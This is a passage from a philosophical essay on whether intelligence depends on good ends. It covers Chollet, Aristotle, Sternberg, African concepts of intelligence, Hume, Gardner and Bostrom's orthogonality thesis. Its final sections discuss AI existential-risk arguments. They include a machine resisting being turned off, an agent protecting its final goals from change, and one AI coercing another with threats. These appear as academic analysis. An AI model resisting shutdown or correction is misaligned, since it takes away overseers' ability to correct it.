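If a system did well in environments it had never encountered, Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 verdict would be too sweeping for that system. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 are weaker evidence against the verdict, because the models had probably trained on the same tasks. Such scores also don't establish how efficient a system is in Chollet's sense, because they don't account for training before the test. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans", and matching human scores isn't enough to show that.

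### The case for counting results alone

Much of what people admire as intelligence depends on stored knowledge. A doctor with thirty years of experience may recognise a rare disease in a minute, while a brilliant student takes a day to work it out from a textbook. A patient would be right to prefer the doctor. Under Chollet's definition, her speed isn't itself evidence of high intelligence, since she needed thirty years to acquire it.

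A defender of Chollet can say that the patient wants expertise, which is worth more than intelligence here. That is reasonable, but it means the more intelligent agent isn't always the better one to consult. And unlike Block's machine, the doctor has to work out which of her stored cases matter and how this patient differs from them, because no two patients are exactly alike. Stored knowledge counts against intelligence only to the extent that it replaces this kind of thinking.

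To measure efficiency, we also have to decide when learning began. Suppose a ten-year-old and a language model each solve an ARC puzzle after seeing three pairs of grids. If learning began with the puzzle, both needed only three examples. If we also count earlier learning, the child has had about 51,000 waking hours, assuming fourteen a day, to learn about shapes, colours and counting, and the model has had a huge amount of text and perhaps thousands of similar puzzles. We have no obvious way to compare hours of experience with amounts of text.

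Natural selection shaped the human brain over an immense period, and critics of efficiency measures can also ask why that doesn't count as training. Chollet's formula counts the useful knowledge a baby starts with, but not the time evolution took to produce it. Likewise, someone who treats a model's earlier training as part of its built-in knowledge must still count what the model learned from it, so the total is the same under either label, as with system C.

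This answer is consistent, but it relies on quantities that nobody knows how to measure. Researchers can count the puzzles in a training set, but they can't tell how much a newborn's brain or a library of novels contributes to solving a puzzle about grey cells. Comparisons of efficiency between agents with very different histories therefore depend heavily on guesses. They are much more trustworthy between two children from the same school, or between two programs that start with the same built-in knowledge and the same data.

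Someone who counts only results can also answer many of Chollet's objections by testing more widely. Beger and colleagues, for example, asked models to use a rule in five ways, and learned something about how the models handled the rule without looking inside them. Still, a tester has to keep finding questions that the agent hasn't seen, so even someone who looks only at results needs to know something about how the agent learned.

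### Borrowed plans and old customs

The poisoner seems less impressive if he took his whole plan from an old detective novel. He kills the same person and gets the same money, but like Jones he is using someone else's ideas. He would have shown more intelligence if he had worked out the plan himself from a few facts about poisons. The wickedness of the murder doesn't affect how we judge his intelligence in either case. Under Chollet's formula, whoever sets the scope can choose which tasks count and could leave murder out, but the poisoner would probably learn permitted tasks just as quickly.

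A community could be very efficient at learning to fish and still destroy its stock. If its members learned to find the shoals in two years instead of twenty, the stock would probably collapse sooner. Suppose a neighbouring village has an old custom against fishing in the spring, when the fish breed. Nobody there remembers the reason for it or has ever thought about how fish populations grow, but the inherited custom preserves the stock. Judged by results over thirty years, the village does much better than the first community, although its members may have worked out much less for themselves.

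But the custom may fail if the sea gets warmer and the fish begin to breed in the autumn. The villagers would then need to notice the change and replace a rule that had always worked. Their good record would be no evidence that they could do this.

### When each measure is useful

For tasks that are well known and unlikely to change, results are a better measure than how the skill was acquired. A passenger wants a pilot who can land the plane in a crosswind, however many lessons it took. An employer who needs an accurate translation has little reason to care whether the translator learned the language in two years or ten. For these purposes, a slow learner is a better choice than a fast learner who is less skilled.

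How someone acquired a skill matters more when the next task will be different from the last. A school deciding which children could manage a more advanced course should consider which of them had tutors. A company sending someone to open an office in an unfamiliar country has reason to ask how she coped with earlier moves. Developers who want to know whether a machine can deal with situations they didn't foresee need to know what it was trained on, because a perfect score on familiar questions is weak evidence that it can answer unfamiliar ones.

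Scientific comparisons of intelligence need information about both skill and how it was acquired. If two animals learn the same maze, both have the skill, but the number of trials each needed shows which learned it faster. The researcher also has to allow for relevant experience, such as one animal having lived in burrows with a similar layout. If she can't find out what an animal already knew, she can still report which mazes it solves, but she should be cautious about calling it more intelligent than another.

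## Definitions that require good ends

The poisoner is intelligent under almost every definition so far, though he may lose some credit for taking his plan from a novel. Some philosophers and psychologists reject this result because they think that when someone uses a fine mind to do serious harm, his thinking is flawed as well as his character.

Aristotle made the classic argument for a view of this kind in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (chapters 12 and 13). He distinguished cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has chosen, from practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the ability to deliberate well about how to act. He held that a bad person can't have practical wisdom, for roughly these reasons:

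1. Reasoning about what to do starts from an end, which is some view of what is best.
2. Only a good person sees correctly what is best, because vice distorts people's judgement of it.
3. A bad person therefore starts from a false premise, even if every later step is sound.
4. Nobody who starts from a false premise about what is best is deliberating well.

On this view, the poisoner is like an accountant who adds correctly but has miscopied the opening balance. The poisoner assumed that an inheritance matters more than his relative's life, so his careful planning led him to the wrong action. This is the best argument for counting harmful ends against intelligence, because it rests on a mistake in his thinking and not just on disapproval.

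The difficulty is in the second step. The accountant can find her mistake by looking at last month's accounts, but it isn't obvious what the poisoner could look at to find his. If he agrees that the murder was wrong and doesn't care, he may not have a false belief.

Aristotle thought wicked people could be clever. He considered cleverness praiseworthy when its goal is noble and mere villainy when its goal is base, and he thought practical wisdom requires cleverness but isn't the same thing. Earlier in Book VI, he allowed that a bad person may get exactly what he set out to get by calculation. His argument is therefore a reason to deny that the poisoner is wise, but not that he is intelligent, unless "intelligence" means something closer to practical wisdom than to cleverness.

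### Social value and bandits

In *The Meaning of Intelligence* (1943), George Stoddard listed seven marks of intelligent activity: difficulty, complexity, abstractness, economy, adaptiveness to a goal, social value and originality. The poisoner's plan has several of these but no social value, so he ranks below a doctor who matches him in everything else. The list doesn't settle whether he ranks above or below an honest man who is a little less original, because it gives the marks no relative weights.

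Social value can also change long after the work is finished. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, any practical difference to the world. His field, number theory, later became the basis of the encryption that protects bank payments. If social value is part of intelligence, then some number theorists became more intelligent after they died, because their work became useful.

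The Italian economic historian Carlo Cipolla gave other people's interests a larger role in his half-joking essay *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity* (1976), which sorts people by who gains and who loses from what they do.

| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| The person gains | Intelligent | Bandit |
| The person loses | Helpless | Stupid |

A thief who takes £100 from his victim is what Cipolla called a perfect bandit, because society as a whole is no poorer. A thief who breaks a £300 window to steal a £100 radio is closer to being stupid. Cipolla valued each person's gains and losses by that person's own standards, so the poisoner, who took a life for some money, is also closer to being stupid. The members of the fishing community ruined one another and themselves, so they fit his definition of stupid people.

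A critic of harmful ends would want these verdicts, but Cipolla based them on the results of people's actions, not on their abilities. By his definition, someone who chooses a business partner by tossing a coin and happens to make them both rich counts as intelligent. Cipolla even claimed that stupid people are as common among Nobel prizewinners as in any other group, which would be absurd if he had meant people who lack mental ability.

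### Rising scores and growing dangers

The most developed recent theory of this kind is Sternberg's theory of adaptive intelligence. He begins by observing that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, yet people now threaten their own survival through such things as record carbon dioxide emissions, nuclear weapons, and air pollution, which he links to about 4.2 million deaths a year. Some of the most intelligent people, as measured by tests, invented the technology responsible. If intelligence is adaptation, it seems strange that people with more of it would endanger their species.

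Sternberg considers several ways to avoid this conclusion and rejects most of them. One is that the ability measured by tests has nothing to do with survival. He replies by asking what else intelligence could be for. Another is that intelligence helps individuals adapt, not the species. He objects that nobody has clearly defined individual adaptation. Psychologists have relied on school grades, income and supervisors' ratings, which reflect what their own culture values. He wonders in what sense a lawyer who gets murderers off on technicalities is successful.

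Sternberg's *Adaptive Intelligence* adds a thought experiment about such measures of success. Suppose the top universities admitted only tall people, and employers recruited only from those universities. Tall people would soon hold most of the powerful jobs, and researchers would find that height predicts success. They would be right, but only because society had given tall people the opportunities. This is a fair warning about using income to validate a test, but it doesn't show that individual adaptation is an empty idea, because we can judge how well a person is doing by her own goals, whatever her income.

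A third possibility is that intelligent life always destroys itself in the end. Some people have suggested this to explain why no aliens have visited Earth. Sternberg answers that intelligence is adaptive by definition, so it can't be fatally maladaptive. But if the abilities we now call intelligence do lead to extinction, this definition would at most give us a reason to rename them.

The remaining option is to attribute harmful acts to greed, narcissism or foolishness rather than a lack of intelligence. Sternberg partly took this approach when he added wisdom to the creative, analytical and practical skills in an earlier theory. He later considered this only a partial solution. Suppose someone designs a weapon that could destroy civilisation, makes sure it works and arranges its flawless delivery, but was extremely unwise to start the project. If the four skills count equally and she scores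 0 for wisdom and 10 for each of the others, her average is still 7.5. Her score would fall to the bottom only if wisdom were necessary for high intelligence.

Sternberg therefore includes results in his definition of intelligence. Adaptive intelligence requires behaviour that helps a species or a gene pool survive, so anyone who knowingly helps to make the planet uninhabitable falls short, whatever the motive. This rules out greed as an excuse only by stipulation, and doesn't show that a greedy person reasons any worse than a generous one.

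The puzzle that led Sternberg to his definition is also weaker than it looks. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it isn't surprising that more intelligent people can do more damage, just as stronger people can hit harder. And the twentieth century went rather well by the standard of survival, since the world's population grew from about 1.6 billion to about 6 billion. Sternberg can reply that the harm will come later. He may be right, but in that case nobody can yet tell how adaptively intelligent the people of that century were.

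What is good for a gene pool can also be bad for the species, although Sternberg says his arguments apply to both. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, which makes their mothers ready to mate with him sooner. This helps spread his genes but leaves the species with fewer cubs. A definition of intelligence based on survival has to specify whose survival counts before it can classify the lion's behavior.

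### Wisdom and the common good

The poisoner needn't fail a survival test, since one murder makes no difference to the survival of the species, but he does fail a test based on the common good. That idea is clearest in Sternberg's account of wisdom. Sternberg and Glück's *Wisdom* defines wisdom as applying one's knowledge and skills towards a common good. A wise person does this by balancing her own interests with other people's and with larger ones, considering the long term as well as the short, and acting on positive ethical values. She does so in order to adapt to her environment, change it or choose another.

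Sternberg and Glück give the example of Paul, a teacher with three children, whose sick mother wants to move in with him. She is afraid of dying alone and refuses to consider assisted living. His wife is willing to have her, but he expects it to be very hard on the family. Sternberg and Glück suggest that she might live with the family for six months as a trial, or find a home nearby. They don't claim that either solution is perfect. The solutions are wise because Paul considers everyone affected and how the situation may change as his mother gets sicker and his children grow up.

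The poisoner is unwise by this definition. The definition also shows why wisdom and intelligence need separate names. Sternberg and Glück describe wise people as smart people who use their strengths for a common good, so they need a concept of being smart that doesn't already include good ends. That concept is much the same as Aristotle's cleverness. If we made the common good a condition of intelligence too, "intelligent" would mean nearly the same as "wise", and we would need a new word for the strengths that wise people use well.

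One set of studies suggests that people connect wisdom with particular values. Participants filled in a questionnaire about values twice, once for themselves and once as they thought a very wise person would. They expected the wise person to care about the welfare of her own group and justice for everyone in the world, to think for herself, and to have no interest in power over others. Even participants who cared rather little about people outside their own group expected a wise person to care more about them. These answers support a definition of wisdom that includes good ends, but they don't show whether people think of intelligence the same way.

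### How people use the word

Some evidence suggests that people partly include good ends in their idea of intelligence. For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), researchers asked people in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence. According to future4earth's *On Human Intelligence*, the three factors behind Americans' answers in this line of research were practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included having a social conscience and being honest with oneself and others, neither of which fits the poisoner.

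Several African languages have words that connect intelligence with responsibility. The psychologist Robert Serpell studied one of them, *nzelu*, among Chewa speakers in rural Zambia. Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his book, quotes his conclusion that the concept is "a conflation of cognitive alacrity with social responsibility". When villagers ranked their schoolchildren by *nzelu*, they considered whether an adult could send a child to do a difficult job, and whether the child was attentive, trustworthy and cooperative.

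Oppong (2020), in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, lists wisdom, expertise (*chenjela*) and cooperative responsibility (*tumikila*) as the components of *nzelu* that Serpell found. The word *nzelu* can also mean the wisdom component alone. Serpell's study covered 46 children and 61 adults. Serpell also found that pupils who failed to get into secondary school usually blamed their own lack of *nzelu*. The selection examination didn't test cooperation, so the word seems to have meant something closer to academic ability in that setting.

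Luo speakers in Kenya use four words for the qualities that express intelligence. In an example that Oppong quotes, a boy wakes to find no food in his grandmother's house. He shows *paro* (thoughtfulness and initiative) in recognising the problem, *winjo* (comprehension) in working out that he can make charcoal and sell it in town, and *rieko* (skill) in doing so at a profit. By giving all the money to his grandmother, he shows *luoro* (respect and consideration). If he had kept the money, he would have lacked *luoro*, but his plan would have been just as good.

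Luo raters also distinguished somewhat between ability and consideration in real children. Classmates, teachers and other adults rated 86 children, and the ratings formed two factors, one for cognitive competence and one for social and emotional competence. Only *rieko* and the cognitive factor correlated with Western ability tests and with achievement in English and mathematics. Luo speakers may value the four qualities together, but they can evidently distinguish them in individual children.

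The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye makes a similar distinction in explaining the Akan concept of wisdom, *nyansa*. He writes that someone who cleverly deceives people shouldn't count as wise, "however smart or knowledgeable he might be". Aristotle took a similar view of the clever villain. Oppong treats *nyansa* as part of an African model of cognitive ability, but Gyekye assumes that the deceiver may be smart.

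The evidence on local concepts is also thin. Oppong's database search produced 4,704 records, but only three studies met his criteria. The third was of Ewe speakers in Togo, who distinguished the intelligence needed for school, for practical life and for getting on with others. *Global minds* (Elansary, Aleghfeli and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 131 people caring for young children in Brazil, Ghana, Guatemala, Hong Kong and Lebanon. In all five places, caregivers mentioned communication as a sign of a smart child. A sense of responsibility, such as washing dirty bowls when asked, was a theme only in Ghana. The children were three or younger, so perhaps few caregivers were thinking about responsibility yet.

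Conceptions also vary within a region. In *Perspectives on early childhood development in China*, parents, grandparents and teachers describing an intelligent young child mentioned emotional intelligence most often. But future4earth describes an earlier study in which Chinese conceptions consisted of verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, note that some cultures don't share the Western emphasis on mental speed. In Uganda, rural Baganda associated their word for intelligence with slowness, while teachers in the towns associated it with speed.

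Most of these studies are also limited because they ask people to describe intelligence in others. Parents tend to describe a child they would be glad to have, and people describing an intelligent person usually think of someone they admire. Researchers would learn more by describing a skilful fraudster and asking whether he is intelligent. Translation adds to the uncertainty, because if *nzelu* covers intelligence, skill and wisdom, its moral meaning may come only from the sense of wisdom.

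Perhaps people include good conduct because the word "intelligent" is a kind of praise. In *What is intelligent life?*, Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence is a label for a mixture of traits that helped our ancestors thrive, rather than a single thing in nature, and that people recognise it much as they recognise beauty. An early human who saw a neighbour escape a leopard, perhaps by climbing a tree or using a pointed stick, had good reason to notice and copy what she did.

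Even if the label marks what we value in one another, the poisoner can still be called intelligent. We value strength, for example, and still recognise it in someone who uses it against us. Desmond and Haslam say that people needed to recognise intelligence both in those they should befriend and in those they should "watch out for". It was at least as important to notice a cunning enemy as a cunning friend.

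### When every crew reasons well

The fishery seems to support Sternberg, because a whole community destroys what it lives on. He tells a similar story about farmers who share a pasture. One lets his cattle eat more than their share, the others copy him to avoid losing out, and eventually the grass is gone. Sternberg questions how intelligent the farmers were, because he thinks that people who neglect the long term have a flaw in their intelligence.

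But crews that do consider the long term can still ruin a fishery. Suppose ten crews share a fishing ground, and each has to decide whether to fish hard or with restraint. Fishing hard earns a crew 4 extra units now, but the damage to the stock costs 10 units of future income, which the ten crews bear equally. If everyone shows restraint, each crew earns 20 units in total, future years included. One crew's earnings then depend on what it does and what the other nine do:

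| | Other nine show restraint | Other nine fish hard |
|---|---|---|
| It shows restraint | 20 | 11 |
| It fishes hard | 23 | 14 |

Whatever the others do, the crew earns 3 units more by fishing hard, because it keeps all 4 units of the gain and bears only 1 unit of the damage. If all ten crews reason this way, each ends up with 14 units instead of 20. None of them is being short-sighted, because the figures already include future effects. A more intelligent crew might only realize sooner that it earns more by fishing hard.

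The crew could make a different decision without getting any better at reasoning. If it cared as much about the other crews as about itself, it would compare a gain of 4 with a loss of 10 and hold back. Or the community could fine any crew 5 units for fishing hard. Fishing hard would then earn the crew 18 instead of 20 if the others held back, and 9 instead of 11 if they didn't, so it would hold back out of self-interest. A collapsed fishery therefore doesn't show that the people who fished it were unintelligent, because they may have had selfish goals or bad rules.

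Sternberg could reply that it takes intelligence to invent good rules and get people to accept them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described how fishers at Alanya in Turkey did this after years of fighting over the best places to fish. After more than a decade of trial and error, they agreed to draw lots for starting places and move along one place each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. Their problem was sharing places rather than preserving the fish stock, but their example shows that a group can change the incentives its members face.

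This reply has some force, since a community that could agree on a catch limit and never tries does show a lack of intelligence. But the community fails by its own standards, so we can criticise it without requiring its ends to be good.

### What to call the poisoner's ability

A detective investigating the poisoning might waste weeks looking for a careless mistake if a colleague told her that the killer wasn't intelligent. She needs a word for his ability to learn, plan and anticipate what other people will do. People who reserve "intelligent" for those with good ends could call him cunning, but psychologists would still want to study the ability itself, since it may be the same one that makes someone a good doctor.

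Sternberg's weapon-maker raises the same problem. Suppose another engineer builds an identical device to break up an asteroid heading for Earth. The two engineers solved the same problems in the same way. The second acted far better, but it is hard to see what we would gain by also saying that she was better at thinking. Sternberg partly allows for this by keeping the name "general intelligence" for what the tests measure, so the poisoner and the weapon-maker can have plenty of general intelligence and still lack adaptive intelligence. But this concedes that one familiar kind of intelligence doesn't depend on ends.

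### Disagreement about the common good

Sternberg and Glück admit that the common good is hard to identify. People easily confuse it with the good of their own group, as the Crusaders did when they set out to convert others for their supposed benefit. We may also disagree with someone about what is good for her, as parents do with teenagers.

In their example, more nuclear energy could replace coal and slow climate change, but after another accident like Chernobyl, people would call its supporters extremely unwise. Suppose that two equally well-informed energy ministers disagree about whether to build reactors. If intelligence requires serving the common good, a psychologist must decide which policy is better before she can say which minister is more intelligent. By Carnap's standards, such a concept would be much less exact than one that doesn't depend on the policy question.

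Sternberg and Glück think that almost every culture shares values such as compassion, fairness and honesty. They may be right, but both ministers could accept all these values and still disagree about reactors. Sternberg and Glück also point out that some terrorists believe they are acting ethically, so it isn't enough for a person to follow her own conscience; somebody has to decide which values are positive.

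Sternberg answers the charge that he is bringing values into psychology by saying that test designers have already done so. He asks why saving the species should be a matter of values when asking people for the next number in a series isn't. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks IQ tests are free of values, because choosing to test number series rather than navigation, for example, reflects what some societies care about.

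However, a value can guide the choice of what to measure without affecting the result. An optician tests eyesight with letters because people want to read, but a patient's eyesight is no worse if he reads for a harmful purpose. Sternberg's condition, by contrast, makes the score depend on whether the person's conduct is good for others or for the species.

He also considers a society that burns coal because its members believe this benefits humanity. He allows that people with such false beliefs may have shown adaptive intelligence if they relied on the best science of their day. This sensible concession changes the test from whether people's conduct helped the species survive to how well they used what they could have known. As under Wang's definition, the fishing community fails this test only once it ignores the evidence of decline. The poisoner passes it throughout, because he made excellent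 use of the evidence he had.

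## Definitions that leave ends out

Someone who calls the poisoner intelligent is leaving his ends out of the assessment, not excusing him. Some writers defend this by arguing that a choice of ends can't be a mistake in reasoning, and others by arguing that an ability is distinct from its use.

### Hume on reason and desire

The classic argument comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume thought that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the arithmetic only tells him how much that is. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who cares about neither. Hume inferred that reasoning can't oppose a desire either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reasoning alone can't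 produce one. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", meaning desires and emotions.

Hume's second argument was that a desire can't be false the way a belief can, because it doesn't represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. We can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't work. A woman who wants a fruit because she expects it to be delicious will stop wanting it once she learns that it isn't. Her mistake was in her judgement, not in her desire. Hume held that if a man makes no such mistake, it isn't unreasonable for him to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort.

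The poisoner passes both of Hume's tests, since the inheritance existed and the poison worked. An accountant who miscopies her opening balance makes a factual mistake, but on Hume's view the poisoner's indifference to his relative can't be one, because it isn't a claim about anything.

Hume could also explain why so many people feel that the poisoner has made a mistake. He thought some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we take them for reasoning. Most people have these desires without noticing them, so when a man lacks these feelings, they mistake the lack for bad reasoning.

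The weak point in Hume's argument is his assumption that reasoning deals only with truth and falsity. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) objected that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire could then be irrational simply because it gives no good reason to act.

### Burt and Gardner

Psychologists have had more practical reasons for leaving ends out. When Cyril Burt called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral", he was writing about children who fall behind at school. In the longer passage that Legg and Hutter reprint, he adds that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. This is useful to a teacher, because a child who can't follow long division and one who can't be bothered with it may both get every sum wrong but need different help. Lowering a child's score for bullying would not make the test more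 useful to her.

Howard Gardner rejects the idea of a single general intelligence, but he agrees with Burt about ends. In *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2023) calls intelligences "value-neutral" and points out that the poet Goethe and the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels both had considerable linguistic intelligence in German. MI Oasis' *Intertwining Multiple Intelligences and Good Work* adds the example of Nelson Mandela and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic, who were both good at understanding other people. Mandela used this ability to inspire his fellow citizens, while Milosevic used it to stir up ethnic hatred. The success of Goebbels's propaganda would be hard to explain if he had not been good with words.

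Gardner separates the question of how an intelligence works from the question of how people should use it. He cares about both, and has spent some twenty years studying what makes people good workers and citizens. In *Using Our Intelligences for Good, Not Bad*, he says that Daniel Goleman, who writes about emotional intelligence, combines the two questions.

Gardner includes values in his own definition of an intelligence, which is the ability to solve problems or create products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings". But a culture's values only determine which abilities count as intelligences, so misusing an ability doesn't lower anyone's score. A culture can also value a product that isn't good, as Nazi Germany valued Goebbels's speeches.

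### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Its orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal. One agent might want to relieve suffering, while another, just as intelligent, might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

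The definition and the thesis are separate claims. The definition alone implies that an agent's goals don't count for or against its intelligence. If the poisoner and a doctor are equally good at finding means, they are equally intelligent, whatever they want. This needs no evidence, because Bostrom has chosen to use "intelligence" that way.

Defining intelligence without mentioning goals doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goal can exist. We define height without mentioning age, but no newborn baby is two metres tall. Intelligence and goals might be connected in a similar way. Perhaps any mind above a certain level of intelligence would come to care about others, even though caring isn't part of what we measure.

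Bostrom supports the thesis mainly by arguing that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A chess program, for example, looks ahead, scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search finds ways to lose. But a chess program can't consider whether winning is worthwhile, so the example can't show what would happen to a mind that could.

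Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that his claim is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to build an agent with a particular goal.

He also does not rely on Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone by themselves. If Hume was right, no amount of learning could force a new goal on an agent. But if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might still have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

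*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a weaker version of the thesis, that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This version is easier to defend, because one brilliant person with a terrible goal would be enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good ends. Showing that every goal is possible would take more than examples of such people, however many there were.

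*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the stronger version, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is a good reason to doubt that evolution would ever produce a brilliant creature that cared only about counting sand. But it doesn't link intelligence to good ends, because the desire for wealth that motivated the poisoner may have evolved just as kindness did.

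### Müller and Cannon's objection

The orthogonality thesis has become well known because it is part of an argument that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
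3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain of interest. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the meaning of the word changes between premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

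They consider using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, the premise about goals looks false. People think about ethics, so a mind that greatly exceeded us in every domain would do that better too. And a person raised to live for counting sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the premise about losing control becomes doubtful. A program that plays Go better than any human is no threat to humanity, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

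They describe this as an ability to move between narrower and wider frames, and illustrate it with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The fishing community lacked this kind of thinking. But the general still wants to win the war. She has given up an instrumental goal for a larger one, as anyone good at finding means would do. Reflecting on her final goal would require asking whether the war was worth winning.

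### Whether an agent would change its goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways to argue that a generally intelligent agent could still have any goal. They reject all four because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered their rejections one by one in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

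| Possible claim about intelligent agents | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| They can't reflect on their goals | A superintelligent agent can, by definition |
| They can, but they wouldn't | They would sometimes, but nobody knows how often |
| They would reflect but never revise their goals | This is nearly true of final goals, with some special exceptions |
| They would revise their goals but not act on the new ones | This is impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

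Häggström expects agents to reflect constantly on their instrumental goals. People step back from their lives more often than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligent machine would do so even more, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation. Whether a machine would reflect at all might depend on its design.

His answer about acting on new goals settles the matter by definition. It suits a machine better than a person, because a smoker who has sincerely decided to quit and then lights a cigarette seems to have a goal she isn't acting on.

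The most important claim is that agents would rarely revise their final goals. Suppose an AI wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It needs some criterion for comparing the two goals. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, its criterion is still the number of paperclips. With some invented figures, it might face this choice:

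| | Paperclips made | Forest preserved |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its goal | 1,000,000 | 0 km² |
| It switches to preserving ecosystems | 1,000 | 500 km² |

An agent that values paperclips keeps its goal because switching would mean 999,000 fewer paperclips. An agent that already cared about ecosystems would see the same figures and prefer the forest. Each agent judges the options by the goal it already has, and neither has overlooked a fact or reasoned badly.

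Bostrom makes the same point more generally. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. People can reason this way too. If someone had offered the poisoner a pill that would make him love his relative, he could have worked out that taking it would cost him the inheritance.

The same reasoning can occasionally favour a change of goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maker's goal and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it comes across if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it obeys. Obeying would leave more paperclips, so the paperclip maker changes its goal. In Bostrom's gentler cases, an agent might make keeping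 its word a final goal so that others will trust it enough to do business, or it might already want to become more compassionate.

### Whether reflection leads to better goals

Häggström goes too far when he says it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental. His reason is that he would be hard-pressed to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. But people use their eyesight to serve all sorts of goals, and eyesight is still the ability to see, not the ability to achieve goals. Similarly, a woman may examine her ambitions because she wants to live well. Her thinking serves a goal, but she is also assessing her goals.

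Häggström also assumes that the agent has a settled final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why such a clever machine couldn't work out that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if the machine then switched goals, its goal had never really been to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This reply can explain away any change of goal. Häggström concedes that it is somewhat circular, because he takes for granted that stable final goals are possible.

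A machine might have a settled goal because its designers gave it one. It is less safe to assume that people have one, and Häggström allows that they may have no final goals at all. In his view, people who try one aim in life after another are confused about what they want. A woman who has spent twenty years trying to get rich may discover that she wanted her father's respect all along, which Häggström can easily describe as a mistake about means. Or she may have wanted money for its own sake and no longer want it. To fit the second case into his account, he would have to say that she always had some deeper goal, and the only evidence for it may be that she changed her mind.

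Müller and Cannon face a greater difficulty, because they need reflection to lead to better goals and not just different ones. A doctor in a poor district may think hard about her goals, decide she was foolish to put strangers before her own comfort, and start putting herself first. If reflection can make people more selfish, a generally intelligent agent could think carefully about its goals and still choose harmful ones.

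They also overstate Bostrom's thesis when they write that it denies "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". Bostrom's claim is about which goals an agent can have, and an agent can think about a goal without adopting it.

According to Müller and Cannon, the usual picture of a superintelligent Go player assumes that it can't have certain thoughts, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal. Häggström answers that the machine could consider this thought as easily as we can. It might not agree, though, because intelligence helps an agent reject false statements as well as accept true ones. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise isn't better when everything else is equal, and an intelligent machine will see that. Müller and Cannon therefore need a sense of "better" that doesn't depend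 on the machine's goals.

### Moral truths and motives

If moral realism is correct, and there are moral truths independent of anyone's goals, an agent could ask which of two goals was really better, just as someone can ask whether 91 is prime whatever she wants the answer to be. Häggström's argument that each goal comes out best when judged by its own standard would then lose much of its force, because the agent would have another standard to use.

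But he points out that moral realism isn't enough. Intelligence would guarantee good conduct only if three things were true:

- There are moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who thought each statement had a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all three at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Häggström is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

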